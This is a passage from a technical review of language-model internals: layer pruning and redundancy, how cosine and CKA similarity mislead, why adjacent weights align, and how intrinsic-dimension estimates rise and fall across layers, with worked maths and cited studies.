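Average benchmark scores understate the damage from pruning. Llama 2 7B already scored at chance on some benchmarks before pruning, such as 33 percent on a three-way choice, so pruning could hardly lower those scores. An older pruning method reduced the same model's MMLU score to below chance, yet the model kept 73 percent of its original average.

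In another experiment, they deleted 9 layers from a version of Llama 2 7B with compressed weights. The model became far worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 8.0 to 40.8, but its MMLU score stayed at 43. Gromov and colleagues saw a milder form of this after healing, when the loss rose steadily with every layer removed while MMLU accuracy stayed flat.

Both groups found the deeper layers easiest to remove, except for the last one. Deleting the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4, and nearly all of that increase came from losing its feed-forward block. Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, without measuring similarity. This worked badly at first, but after healing it did about as well as their main method.

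### The similarity that comes for free

A layer adds an update u to the hidden state x. If u is perpendicular to x and r times as long, then

cos(x, x + u) = |x|² / (|x| |x + u|) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

If an update is one fifth as long as the hidden state it is added to, the cosine between the states before and after is at least about 0.98, whatever the update's direction. The minimum is √(1 − r²), where r is the update's length divided by the hidden state's length. A high cosine between adjacent layers therefore shows that the update is short compared with the running sum, but not what the update does.

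Small changes at each layer can add up to a large change over many layers. If each layer adds a perpendicular update one fifth as long as the current state, the cosine between the first state and the one 20 layers later is 0.68.

Even an untrained network has very similar adjacent layers. Men and colleagues explain this with a result about random weights. Each block receives a normalised copy of the hidden state, so its output has about the same size at every depth, while the running sum keeps growing. Suppose the embedding and all the updates have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. After L layers the hidden state has length √(1 + L), and its cosine with the next one is

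√((L + 1) / (L + 2))

The similarity between adjacent layers is 0.71 for the first layer, 0.96 after 10 layers and 0.98 after 30. These layers are untrained, yet they reproduce both the high similarity and its rise with depth.

### Growing norms

Training could undo this effect by making the weights of later layers larger. Weight decay works against this, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, but doesn't prevent it entirely. GPT-2's mean hidden state grows about elevenfold in length between the first layer and the twelfth, whereas perpendicular updates of equal length would lengthen a state by a factor of only 2.5. So later updates in GPT-2 must be longer than earlier ones, or point more in the direction of the existing state.

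Csordás and colleagues measured the length of each layer's update relative to the hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B. This relative length was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

Norm growth also makes a layer less sensitive to changes in its input. A block's output depends almost entirely on the direction of the hidden state, and a small change turns a long vector less than a short one. If the hidden state is twice as long, the same change has half the effect on the block's output. *Void in Language Models* (2025) reports that the work that introduced the phrase "Curse of Depth" attributes the weakness of deep layers to this effect. On that account, the variance of the hidden state can grow exponentially with depth, so the derivative of a deep layer approaches that of a layer that leaves its input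 unchanged.

Updates become smaller relative to the state only when the state grows proportionally faster than they do, as it does around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Exponential growth alone isn't enough. If every update is perpendicular to the state and one fifth as long, the state's squared length grows by 4 percent per layer, which is exponential, but the ratio stays at one fifth.

### Comparing whole layers with CKA

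Cosine compares two vectors for the same token. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares how two layers arrange a whole set of tokens. Let the rows of X and Y be the centred hidden states of the same tokens in two layers. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. A layer that turned every hidden state by 90 degrees would have a cosine of 0 with its input but a CKA of 1.

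A few wide directions can determine the result. Let λᵢ be the variances along the principal directions of X, μⱼ those of Y, and cᵢⱼ the correlation between the tokens' positions along direction i in X and direction j in Y. Then

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

CKA weights each pair of directions, one from each layer, by the product of their variances. Suppose each layer has one direction with variance 100 and 100 directions with variance 1. If the two layers are perfectly correlated along the high-variance direction and uncorrelated along all the others, CKA is 10,000 / 10,100, or 0.99, even though half of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer.

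In the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, massive activations put 99.5 percent of the raw variance in one direction. If two layers like that have massive activations on the same tokens, their CKA is above 0.9999 regardless of the other tokens' hidden states. Rescaling every hidden state to the same length before computing CKA would largely remove this problem.

According to *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), earlier studies found CKA close to 1 between adjacent middle layers. The paper tested whether CKA identifies layers that a model can do without. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layer selected by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6 percent. Deleting a different layer, selected by how much the predictions change when two layers are swapped, raised it by 2.5 percent. With three layers deleted, the increases were 24.3 percent for CKA and 10.2 percent for the swap-based method.

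### Swapped layers and four proposed stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. When the changes were outside the first and last layers, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions without fine-tuning. Swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one.

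Short updates are enough to explain this. If two adjacent layers compute updates f and g, their normal order turns a hidden state x into x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). When both updates are short, g(x + f(x)) is close to g(x) and f(x + g(x)) is close to f(x), so both orders give roughly x + f(x) + g(x). Deleting the first layer removes f(x) altogether. A model can therefore tolerate swaps even if f and g do completely different things.

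Testing whether neighbouring layers do the same thing requires overwriting one layer's weights with the other's. Garcia also did this, and measured the change in predictions by KL divergence. Neighbouring layers were nearly interchangeable in GPT-2 Medium, where the divergence was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 adjacent pairs. They were clearly not in the newer Qwen3-8B, where it averaged 1.13 in the worse direction, even after Garcia excluded three pairs that gave no finite value.

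Lad and colleagues used their results and earlier work to propose four stages through which a token passes:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation (first layers) | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest; deleting the first layer ruins the predictions |
| Feature engineering (to about halfway) | Build up features of the word and its context | Classifiers can extract more facts from the hidden states, but the prediction hardly develops |
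| Prediction ensembling (from about halfway) | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear; the prediction approaches its final form |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Remove features that are no longer needed | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They tracked the developing prediction with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer. They call the evidence tentative and the boundaries fuzzy. The order in the table is an average, and particular kinds of token may not follow it. Still, the scheme gives a reason why the middle layers are robust. If many components contribute to a prediction in parallel, losing one rarely changes the outcome.

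### Middle layers as sources of embeddings

If the last layers mostly turn features into predictions, the features should be easier to use in the layers before them. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 text-embedding tasks, in which a program classifies, clusters or ranks texts using only their hidden states. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage was between 2 and 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle, both in transformers and in Mamba.

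This result doesn't hold for every model. In four image transformers, accuracy kept rising until the last layer, while a fifth, which predicts image patches in order, was most accurate in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next item moves its best features to the middle, and they explain the dip in entropy there the same way. This is plausible, since the last layer of such a model has to represent the next item more than the current text.

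But some of the gap may come from how the tasks compare vectors. Clustering and ranking depend on distances or cosines, which a few rogue dimensions can dominate in the last layer. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each coordinate, the last layers of their models matched human similarity ratings about as well as the middle layers. Repeating the 32 tasks on standardised hidden states would show how much of the gap remains.

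### Why neighbouring weights look alike

Adjacent layers can have similar hidden states without similar weights, as in the untrained network, but in trained models the weights are similar too. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) compared the input direction to which each weight matrix responds most strongly between adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The average absolute cosine was 0.82 for the query matrices and 0.77 for the key matrices, while unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. The matrices that write to the residual stream also had similar main output directions in adjacent layers. Value matrices were the exception, with an average of 0.13.

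To find the cause, Jeong and colleagues trained small 16-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, and removed one ingredient at a time. Their explanation has two parts. The residual connection passes nearly the same error signal to neighbouring layers:

∂Loss/∂h_l = ∂Loss/∂h_{l+1} (I + ∂f/∂h_l)

Here h_l is the hidden state entering layer l, f is the layer's update and I is the identity matrix. Because of I, adjacent layers received similar gradients from the first training step. At that step, the alignment between adjacent layers was 0.95 for their gradients but only 0.04 for their weights. By the end of training, the alignment of the weights had risen to 0.96. Without residual connections, it reached only 0.36.

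The other ingredient is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In a linear network, rotating a layer's internal coordinates doesn't change what the network computes if the next layer compensates. The loss doesn't penalize these rotations, and Adam's updates gradually introduce them. A function like ReLU ties every layer to the same coordinates. Without a nonlinear function, alignment ended at 0.26. Using one that treats all directions alike, and so still allows rotations, raised it only to 0.44.

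In a linear network that started from very small weights, alignment formed early and then collapsed to 0.16. When Jeong and colleagues removed the drifting component from every update, alignment stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the same period, which supports the claim that drift causes the collapse. In a small transformer, applying a nonlinear function to the value vectors also made the value matrices smoother. The alignment of their main output directions rose from 0.04 to 0.47, while perplexity stayed about the same.

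This is one of the few explanations in the field that start from training, but it mainly covers the leading direction of each matrix, and the experiments on drift used small networks. Jeong and colleagues also leave open whether smooth weights make layers removable. Garcia's results suggest caution, because two layers can respond to similar main directions and still differ too much for one to replace the other.

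### Tasks that deletion damages

The points above make similarity poor evidence that a layer is redundant. A small update can also have a large effect on the model's predictions. For example, a normalised hidden state in a model with 4,096 coordinates has length 64. Adding an update a fiftieth as long gives a new state whose cosine similarity to the old one is 0.9998. If the update points along the difference between two tokens' output vectors, and that difference has length 1, the gap between the tokens' scores changes by 1.28, which makes one token 3.6 times as likely relative to the other as it was before.

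Arithmetic seems to depend on updates that the similarity scores don't reflect. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as soon as they removed any layers. Its HellaSwag scores followed the same pattern, so the damage isn't limited to maths.

Small errors may accumulate over a long answer, which Men and colleagues suspected was why performance collapsed on XSum. Gromov and colleagues tested this by having the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its accuracy still held up when layers were deleted. But writing out the reasoning had lowered the intact model's score from about 69 to 43 percent, so the answers may not have depended much on the written reasoning.

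Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ruled out accumulation more directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting a single layer near the middle substantially reduced accuracy. In a Qwen model, deleting layer 23 sharply increased the number of unbalanced brackets in code. For most layers, by contrast, deleting only that layer did little harm to summaries.

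Fine-tuning repairs only part of this. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K's training problems, with answers that the intact models had generated:

| Model | GSM8K after pruning | after retraining | intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |

Mistral 7B recovered the least, reaching 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1 percent for the intact model. These runs used far less data than the original training, so they don't show that recovery is impossible.

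Removing layers harms longer reasoning even more. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, using Block Influence to choose them. The model's MMLU score fell gradually, but its score on AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, was near zero with a tenth of the layers removed. The paper is less consistent about removing a single layer. In one place it reports that performance on AIME collapsed, and in another that the model still benefited from reasoning for longer. With two or three layers removed, longer reasoning hardly helped, and fine-tuning on 10,000 maths examples did not restore the benefit. The pruned models often got stuck rechecking the same step.

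*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) concludes that a layer's redundancy depends on the model, the data and the measure of success together, not on the layer alone.

### Wasted depth, or small updates that matter

Csordás and colleagues make the best case that models waste depth. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time, only while it processed the early part of a text, and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the top. Harder maths problems and questions that needed more reasoning steps didn't shift the computation to deeper layers. They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 48-layer Qwen model from those of a 28-layer one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more steps.

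The last of these results is the weakest. Both models start from token embeddings and end with predictions, and their hidden states change gradually in between, so one would expect some match by relative depth even if the deeper model performed extra computation.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the study to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the point where layers stop mainly erasing what is in the residual stream and start strengthening it. This point usually came 56 to 75 percent of the way through the model, regardless of model size or task difficulty, including in models trained for long reasoning. The figure depends heavily on the definition. For the 14-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K, it was layer 30 of 48 by this measure, and layer 40 or 45 by two measures based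 on the logit lens. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

The argument that small updates matter starts from another result of Csordás and colleagues, who found that layers in the second half mattered about as much as earlier ones for the token currently being predicted. They interpret this as fine-tuning of probabilities and consider it wasteful to use half the network for it, because only the few most likely tokens matter in practice. But their experiment kept the text fixed. When a model writes its own text, each chosen token becomes part of the input, and one wrong digit can make every later step wrong. Late layers can therefore be essential for solving a maths problem even if they have little direct effect on later hidden states.

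Both views can be partly right. A model may need its late layers and still use them inefficiently, and deleting them only tests whether it needs them. Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on maths problems. Models that didn't have to predict the unpredictable wording of the questions used more of their layers to work out the answers. The comparison used only four examples, but it suggests that how much depth a model uses depends partly on what it has to predict.

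## The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension across layers

Estimates of a language model's intrinsic dimension rise over the early layers, peak before or around the middle, and then fall. Some researchers take the peak as a sign that the model is processing the meaning of the text. But a theorem applied to neural networks in 2026 implies that dimension, strictly defined, can't rise from layer to layer, so it is unclear what the estimates measure.

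### Dimension from neighbour distances

A small enough ball around a hidden state contains no other hidden states, so researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from nearest-neighbour distances. Suppose that points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional patch. A point's nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball whose radius is the distance to the second-nearest neighbour. A ball of half that radius has (1/2)^d of the volume, so the probability that the nearest neighbour is less than half as far away as the second is 1/4 in two dimensions, but only about one in a million in 20 dimensions. In high dimensions, the two distances are nearly always similar.

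The average of ln(T₂/T₁) works out at exactly 1/d. The TwoNN estimator inverts this:

TwoNN estimate = 1 / (average of ln(T₂/T₁) over all points)

The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) uses k neighbours of each point x instead of two, and then averages over the points:

d(x) = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T₁) + ln(T_k/T₂) + … + ln(T_k/T_{k−1})]

A third estimator, GRIDE, usually compares a point's distance to one neighbour with its distance to the neighbour of twice that rank, such as the 32nd and the 64th. In d dimensions, a ball that holds twice as many points has about 2^(1/d) times the radius, so the ratio of the two distances is about 2 on a line and 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

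All three estimators assume that the points are evenly dense out to the farthest neighbour used. TwoNN and MLE are also known to underestimate the dimension. When Schulte and Rügamer sampled 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, both estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension grew.

### The peak and its links to language

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) published the most influential study of the peak, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They used five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia, OLMo and OPT), each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three text collections, split them into batches of 10,000, and applied GRIDE to the hidden states of each sequence's last token.

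The estimates of intrinsic dimension were in the tens. In four models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak appeared near the end. When the researchers shuffled the words of each collection before drawing the sequences, the estimates stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training.

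Cheng and colleagues compared the peak in intrinsic dimension with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual next token. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, surprisal had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how late the peak began (p = 0.01) and −0.46 with its height (p = 0.09). Models that predicted text better tended to have peaks that began earlier and were perhaps higher.

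Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on each layer's hidden states. Probes for superficial facts, such as the length of a sentence, became less accurate as the dimension rose. Probes for two swapped words, an out-of-place word or two clauses in the wrong order reached or came close to their best accuracy within the peak. So did classifiers for toxic comments and for the sentiment of film reviews. Sequences that were nearest neighbours in one model's peak layers also tended to be nearest neighbours in other models' peak layers, though they were often far apart in the input layer. The researchers concluded that the peak marks the first full linguistic analysis of the input.

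Later work found the same rise and fall in many more models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions, using all three estimators. The peak was clearest in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, while the residual stream changed more gradually. In most models, the peak came at about the depth where the logit lens first showed a confident answer.

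In 2026, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* used about 1,800 hidden states per layer, taken from every position in random Wikipedia passages:

| Model | Coordinates | TwoNN, peak | MLE, peak | MLE, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
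| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The widest models have 2.7 times as many coordinates as the narrowest, yet their TwoNN peaks differ by only 15 percent. This similarity might be a common property of language models. It might also come partly from the estimator, because a bias that grows with the true dimension makes different dimensions look more alike.

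### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer start from the strict definition. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a random hidden state falls within distance r of x. The dimension at x is

d(x) = limit of ln μ(B(x, r)) / ln r as r shrinks to 0

If the probability shrinks like r³, the dimension is 3.

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as their inputs. Such a function sends every point within r of x to within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. If the probability around x shrinks like r^d as r goes to 0, the probability around f(x) can't shrink any faster, because the factor L doesn't change the exponent. The output dimension is therefore at most d. It can be lower, as when the function flattens a surface into a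 line.

Linear maps, common activation functions, softmax and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that no layer of such a network can raise the intrinsic dimension of the data, even when the data lie on several separate manifolds. If the true dimension never rises but the estimates do, the bias in the estimates must change with depth. Many researchers already treated the estimates as too low but trusted their pattern across layers, which would be reasonable if the bias were the same in every layer.

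A simpler argument works for language models, and it doesn't require the layers to be Lipschitz. Because a vocabulary is finite, there are only countably many prompts of finite length, and so only countably many hidden states. Each hidden state that can occur therefore has some positive probability c. As the ball around it shrinks, the probability inside never falls below c, so the ratio in the definition goes to 0 and every layer has dimension 0.

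Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this result to images, because one image can change smoothly into another and they regard pixels as a technical approximation to something continuous. That is a judgement about what the data represent, since stored images are also finite in number. The strict definition is useless for text because it always gives 0. A looser notion of dimension could still apply, just as it makes sense to say that a row of printed dots lies along a line even though the dots have dimension 0.

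### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer applied GRIDE to the last tokens of their 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama, Mistral and Pythia to find out what affects the estimates. The estimates rose in the early layers, as in earlier studies. The distances between neighbours also grew, and in the early layers the 1st and 2nd neighbours moved away by about as much as the 32nd and 64th.

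The TwoNN estimate can rise when a point's neighbours all move away by similar amounts. If the two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, the estimate is 1/ln(11/10), or 10.5. If both move 10 units further away, it becomes 1/ln(21/20), or 20.5. The estimate almost doubles even if the points have not gained any dimensions. For example, a layer could move points on a curve apart by similar amounts by winding the curve through more directions, and the curve would still be one-dimensional. In later layers, distant neighbours moved away slightly faster than close ones, and the estimates fell.

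Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the growing distances between neighbours. The length of the hidden states grew in much the same pattern. The number of coordinates is 4,096 throughout and the average cosine hardly changes across layers, so neither could be the cause.

But growth in length alone can't raise the estimate. Doubling every vector turns distances of 10 and 11 into 20 and 22, and the estimate stays at 10.5. The layers must also add something that differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a layer adds a vector of the same length to each prompt's hidden state, and these vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the existing differences between hidden states. Every squared distance then grows by the same amount. If that amount is 300, distances of 10 and 11 become 20 and about 20.5, and the estimate rises from 10.5 to about 39.

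In this example, the differences between prompts also come to fill many more directions, which fits the alternative that Schulte and Rügamer propose. They computed matrix entropy for the same hidden states and found that it rose and fell much as the dimension estimates did. In their view, the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. (Skean and colleagues had found a dip in entropy in the middle layers, not a peak. Schulte and Rügamer subtracted the mean and used only last tokens, which usually have no massive activations.)

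*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) supports this with a purely linear measure, the number of principal directions needed to reconstruct a layer's activations accurately. In all six models tested, reconstructing the outputs of the feed-forward blocks took more directions in the middle layers. The profile hardly depended on the text, with a correlation of at least 0.94 between any two of the six text collections, one of which was Chinese.

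Still, two curves that each rise and fall once will look alike even if they have different causes. Comparing the hidden states with random points that have the same variances but no other structure would be a stronger test. If the random points' TwoNN estimates rose and fell in the same layers, the spread of variance would be enough to explain the peak.

### Does the theorem apply to these measurements?

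The proof holds for attention in the models Schulte and Rügamer tested. Ordinary dot-product attention isn't Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but they point out that it is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. In these models, a normalisation layer bounds the inputs by rescaling every hidden state before attention receives it. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator so that normalising vectors close to zero doesn't cause problems. Another exception they list is top-k gating, which mixture-of-experts routers use and which makes sudden jumps. It can't raise the dimension either, because it is made of finitely many Lipschitz pieces.

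A more serious problem is that a transformer layer acts on the whole sequence, while these studies measure only the last token. The last token's new hidden state isn't a function of its old one alone, because attention also adds information from earlier tokens. Suppose a sequence has two tokens, and the first token's hidden state varies only with a number a, while the last token's varies only with an independent number b. The last token's hidden state then has dimension 1. If attention adds a to it in a perpendicular direction, its dimension rises to 2. The whole sequence already had dimension 2, so the increase is consistent with the theorem.

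In vision transformers, for example, Schulte and Rügamer measured a special summary token that starts as the same vector for every image. Its dimension is therefore 0 at the input and must rise for the token to carry any information about the image. The theorem is a valid objection to rising estimates when researchers measure an entire layer, as in convolutional networks. But for the last tokens of a language model, it allows the dimension to rise up to that of the full input.

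The countability argument still gives dimension 0 for those last tokens, but only at distances far smaller than any between real hidden states, a limit Cheng and colleagues never claimed to measure. They state that dimension depends on the size of the neighbourhood, because noise dominates at very small scales and curvature distorts the estimate at large ones.

Dimension at a finite scale can rise under a Lipschitz function. For example, 100 random points on a strip of length 1 and width 0.001 are typically about 0.01 from their neighbours along the strip. At that scale the points look like a line, and an estimate of about 1 is correct. Stretching the strip's width by a factor of 1,000 is a Lipschitz function with L = 1,000. It turns the strip into a square, on which the same points have an estimated dimension of about 2. The strict dimension is 2 in both cases. An estimator that works at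 a finite scale can therefore be reliable even if its estimates rise across layers. This makes Schulte and Rügamer's suggested requirement, that the estimates of any reliable estimator should at least not rise across layers, too strict for such an estimator.

### How sound is dimension at a finite scale?

A dimension measured at a finite scale is meaningful if the estimate stays about the same over a range of scales. Cheng and colleagues looked for such a plateau by eye. For most combinations of model and text it was between the 16th and the 128th neighbour, and halving or doubling the neighbour rank barely changed the results. Many studies don't check for a plateau. According to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), most local estimators set the scale only implicitly, by fixing the number of neighbours. The choice can greatly affect the findings.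 For example, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports strong correlations between dimension and generalisation in small neighbourhoods, which weaken and may even change sign in larger ones.

Estimators can also fail on simple shapes. In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed points at even intervals along a helix, which is one-dimensional. Each point has a neighbour on either side at nearly the same distance, so the ratio of the distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours (T₂/T₁) is close to 1. The TwoNN estimate grew towards infinity as they added points.

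Noise is a more realistic problem. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), TwoNN gave an estimate of 18.7 instead of 1 for 500 noisy points around a circle in a 32-dimensional space. If the circle has radius 1, neighbours along it are about 0.013 apart. Noise of 0.05 in each coordinate moves every point by about 0.28, so the distances between nearest neighbours come mostly from the noise. The estimate may be close to the peaks of 19 to 22 in real models by coincidence, but a value of 20 is not evidence of a smooth 20-dimensional manifold. There is a different kind of evidence for a few curves that researchers have tied to known variables.

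Linear measures have the sampling problem too. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio, a common way of counting directions from their variances, is heavily biased in small samples.

### Neighbours with the same word and with other words

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found another reason why the scale matters. They compared contexts ending in a noun with contexts ending in a preposition. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each type, with 400 contexts per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

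To isolate this effect, they built eleven sets of 10,000 contexts, with the number of different final nouns ranging from 1 to 10,000 per set. They ran GRIDE, which compares each point's distances to two of its neighbours, at six scales. The scale k is the rank of the farther neighbour. Hidden states of the same word usually form a cluster. In the set with 250 nouns, each noun has 40 contexts. At k = 16, all the neighbours can come from the same noun, and the estimate measures how one word varies with context. At k = 128, at most 39 neighbours can come from the same noun, so at least 89 must come from other nouns, and the estimate mainly measures how different words are arranged.

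Osman and colleagues call these the local and global regimes. If N is the number of contexts and n the number of different words, the farther neighbour first has to be a different word when

k = N/n

This formula, which has no fitted parameters, correctly predicted where the estimates changed at all six scales and in all eight models. MLE showed the same transition. The effect of vocabulary also reverses at this transition, with more distinct nouns lowering the estimate in the local regime and raising it in the global one.

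Ordinary text probably mixes the two regimes. If "the" makes up 6 percent of the words, about 600 of 10,000 random sequences end in it, and the 64 nearest neighbours of such a sequence can all end in "the" too. If only five sequences end in a given word, each of them must have neighbours that end in other words. An estimate for a whole layer, such as those of Cheng and colleagues, then averages two different quantities.

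The mid-layer peak appeared in both regimes, so it doesn't depend on which of the two quantities dominates. Osman and colleagues also found a second, sharper peak in the last layers, but only when k was close to N/n. They attribute it to clusters loosening late in the model, which moves the estimate from the local to the global regime. Ordinary text contains words of every frequency, so some are always near this transition. This may help explain the second peak that Cheng and colleagues saw near the end of their models, though nobody has tested that explanation on their data.

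### Shuffled text and surprise

The effect of shuffling depends on which hidden states researchers compare. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured the dimension of all 1,024 tokens within one prompt instead of the last tokens of many prompts. Across 2,244 prompts, they again found a peak in the early to middle layers, but shuffling the tokens raised the peak.

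They explain the discrepancy by what each measurement compares. The tokens of one coherent prompt share a subject, which keeps their dimension low (around 10), and shuffling destroys what they have in common. The last tokens of unrelated prompts already have little in common, and their dimension is typically around 40. This explains why shuffling raises the first value but not why it lowers the second. Perhaps the last token of a coherent text summarises that text, so that last tokens differ in many ways across prompts, while a shuffled text offers little to summarise. Vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason, because shuffling preserves how often each word occurs. The scale may be a factor, since Cheng and colleagues often used different neighbour ranks for normal and shuffled text (64 and 16 respectively for Llama on one collection).

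The finding that random text has a lower peak in intrinsic dimension holds only for last tokens, so it doesn't support a general rule that meaningful processing requires more dimensions.

The link between dimension and surprisal also changes sign. Viswanathan and colleagues found that prompts with higher average surprisal had higher dimension in all four models they tested, from the early layers on. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, found something similar using pairs of sentences in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one pair, "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting" contains a nested clause, and replacing "that" with "and" removes it. From around the peak onwards, sentences with nested clauses had higher dimension and higher surprisal than those without.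 Both versions end in the same word, so the vocabulary effect that distorted the comparison of nouns and prepositions can't explain the difference.

Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that models with lower surprisal tended to have higher peaks in intrinsic dimension. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared models on the same texts, while the other result compares texts within a single model. Harder texts may spread hidden states over more directions, and better models may distinguish more aspects of any text.

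Viswanathan and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the link within a model. The unembedding is linear, so the scores for the next token should have about the same dimension as the last layer's hidden states. Suppose that every possible set of probabilities for D tokens is equally likely. The average entropy of the prediction is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D

which is 1.93 for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20. More dimensions therefore go with more uncertainty. But in this example the number of candidate tokens determines both. If a model always gave nearly equal probabilities to 1,000 tokens and varied them along a single line, the dimension would be 1 and the entropy close to its maximum of 6.9. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation between entropy and the logarithm of the scores' dimension was 0.6, so the link is real but loose.

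The estimates can be useful even if they don't measure dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the estimates from all layers to recognise malicious prompts, and it was right 90 to 94 percent of the time on three datasets. Two existing safety models scored between 52 and 80 percent. But the classifier was right only 59 to 68 percent of the time on prompts of 100 to 500 tokens from one of the datasets. In another dataset, the harmless examples came from a general text collection, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the type of text.

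### Which findings hold up

The mid-layer peak is well established. It appears with several estimators, in dozens of models and in both of Osman's regimes. The safest description is that, in these layers, a hidden state's nearest neighbours are almost as far away as more distant ones. The most likely reason is a wider spread of variance.

The finding that untrained models have no peak is also sound. Untrained networks have the same Lipschitz layers and countable inputs as trained ones, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a difference. The difference must come from training. How much the peak grows during training is less certain, because for two text collections Cheng and colleagues used the 4th neighbour for an early checkpoint and the 32nd or 64th for later ones.

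The evidence that an early peak predicts better model performance is much weaker. The 15 data points come from only five models, and three of the points are from OPT, where the peak starts about ten layers later than in the other models. Comparing many models trained on the same data would show whether the relationship holds.

The probe results don't depend on any dimension estimate. Syntax and meaning become easy to read out in the same layers where neighbour distances become more equal, and different models arrange texts similarly there. The evidence doesn't establish that the model needs the extra spread to analyse the text. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing this by removing layers and limiting the dimension of individual layers while a model processes language.

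## Circles, counting curves and belief states

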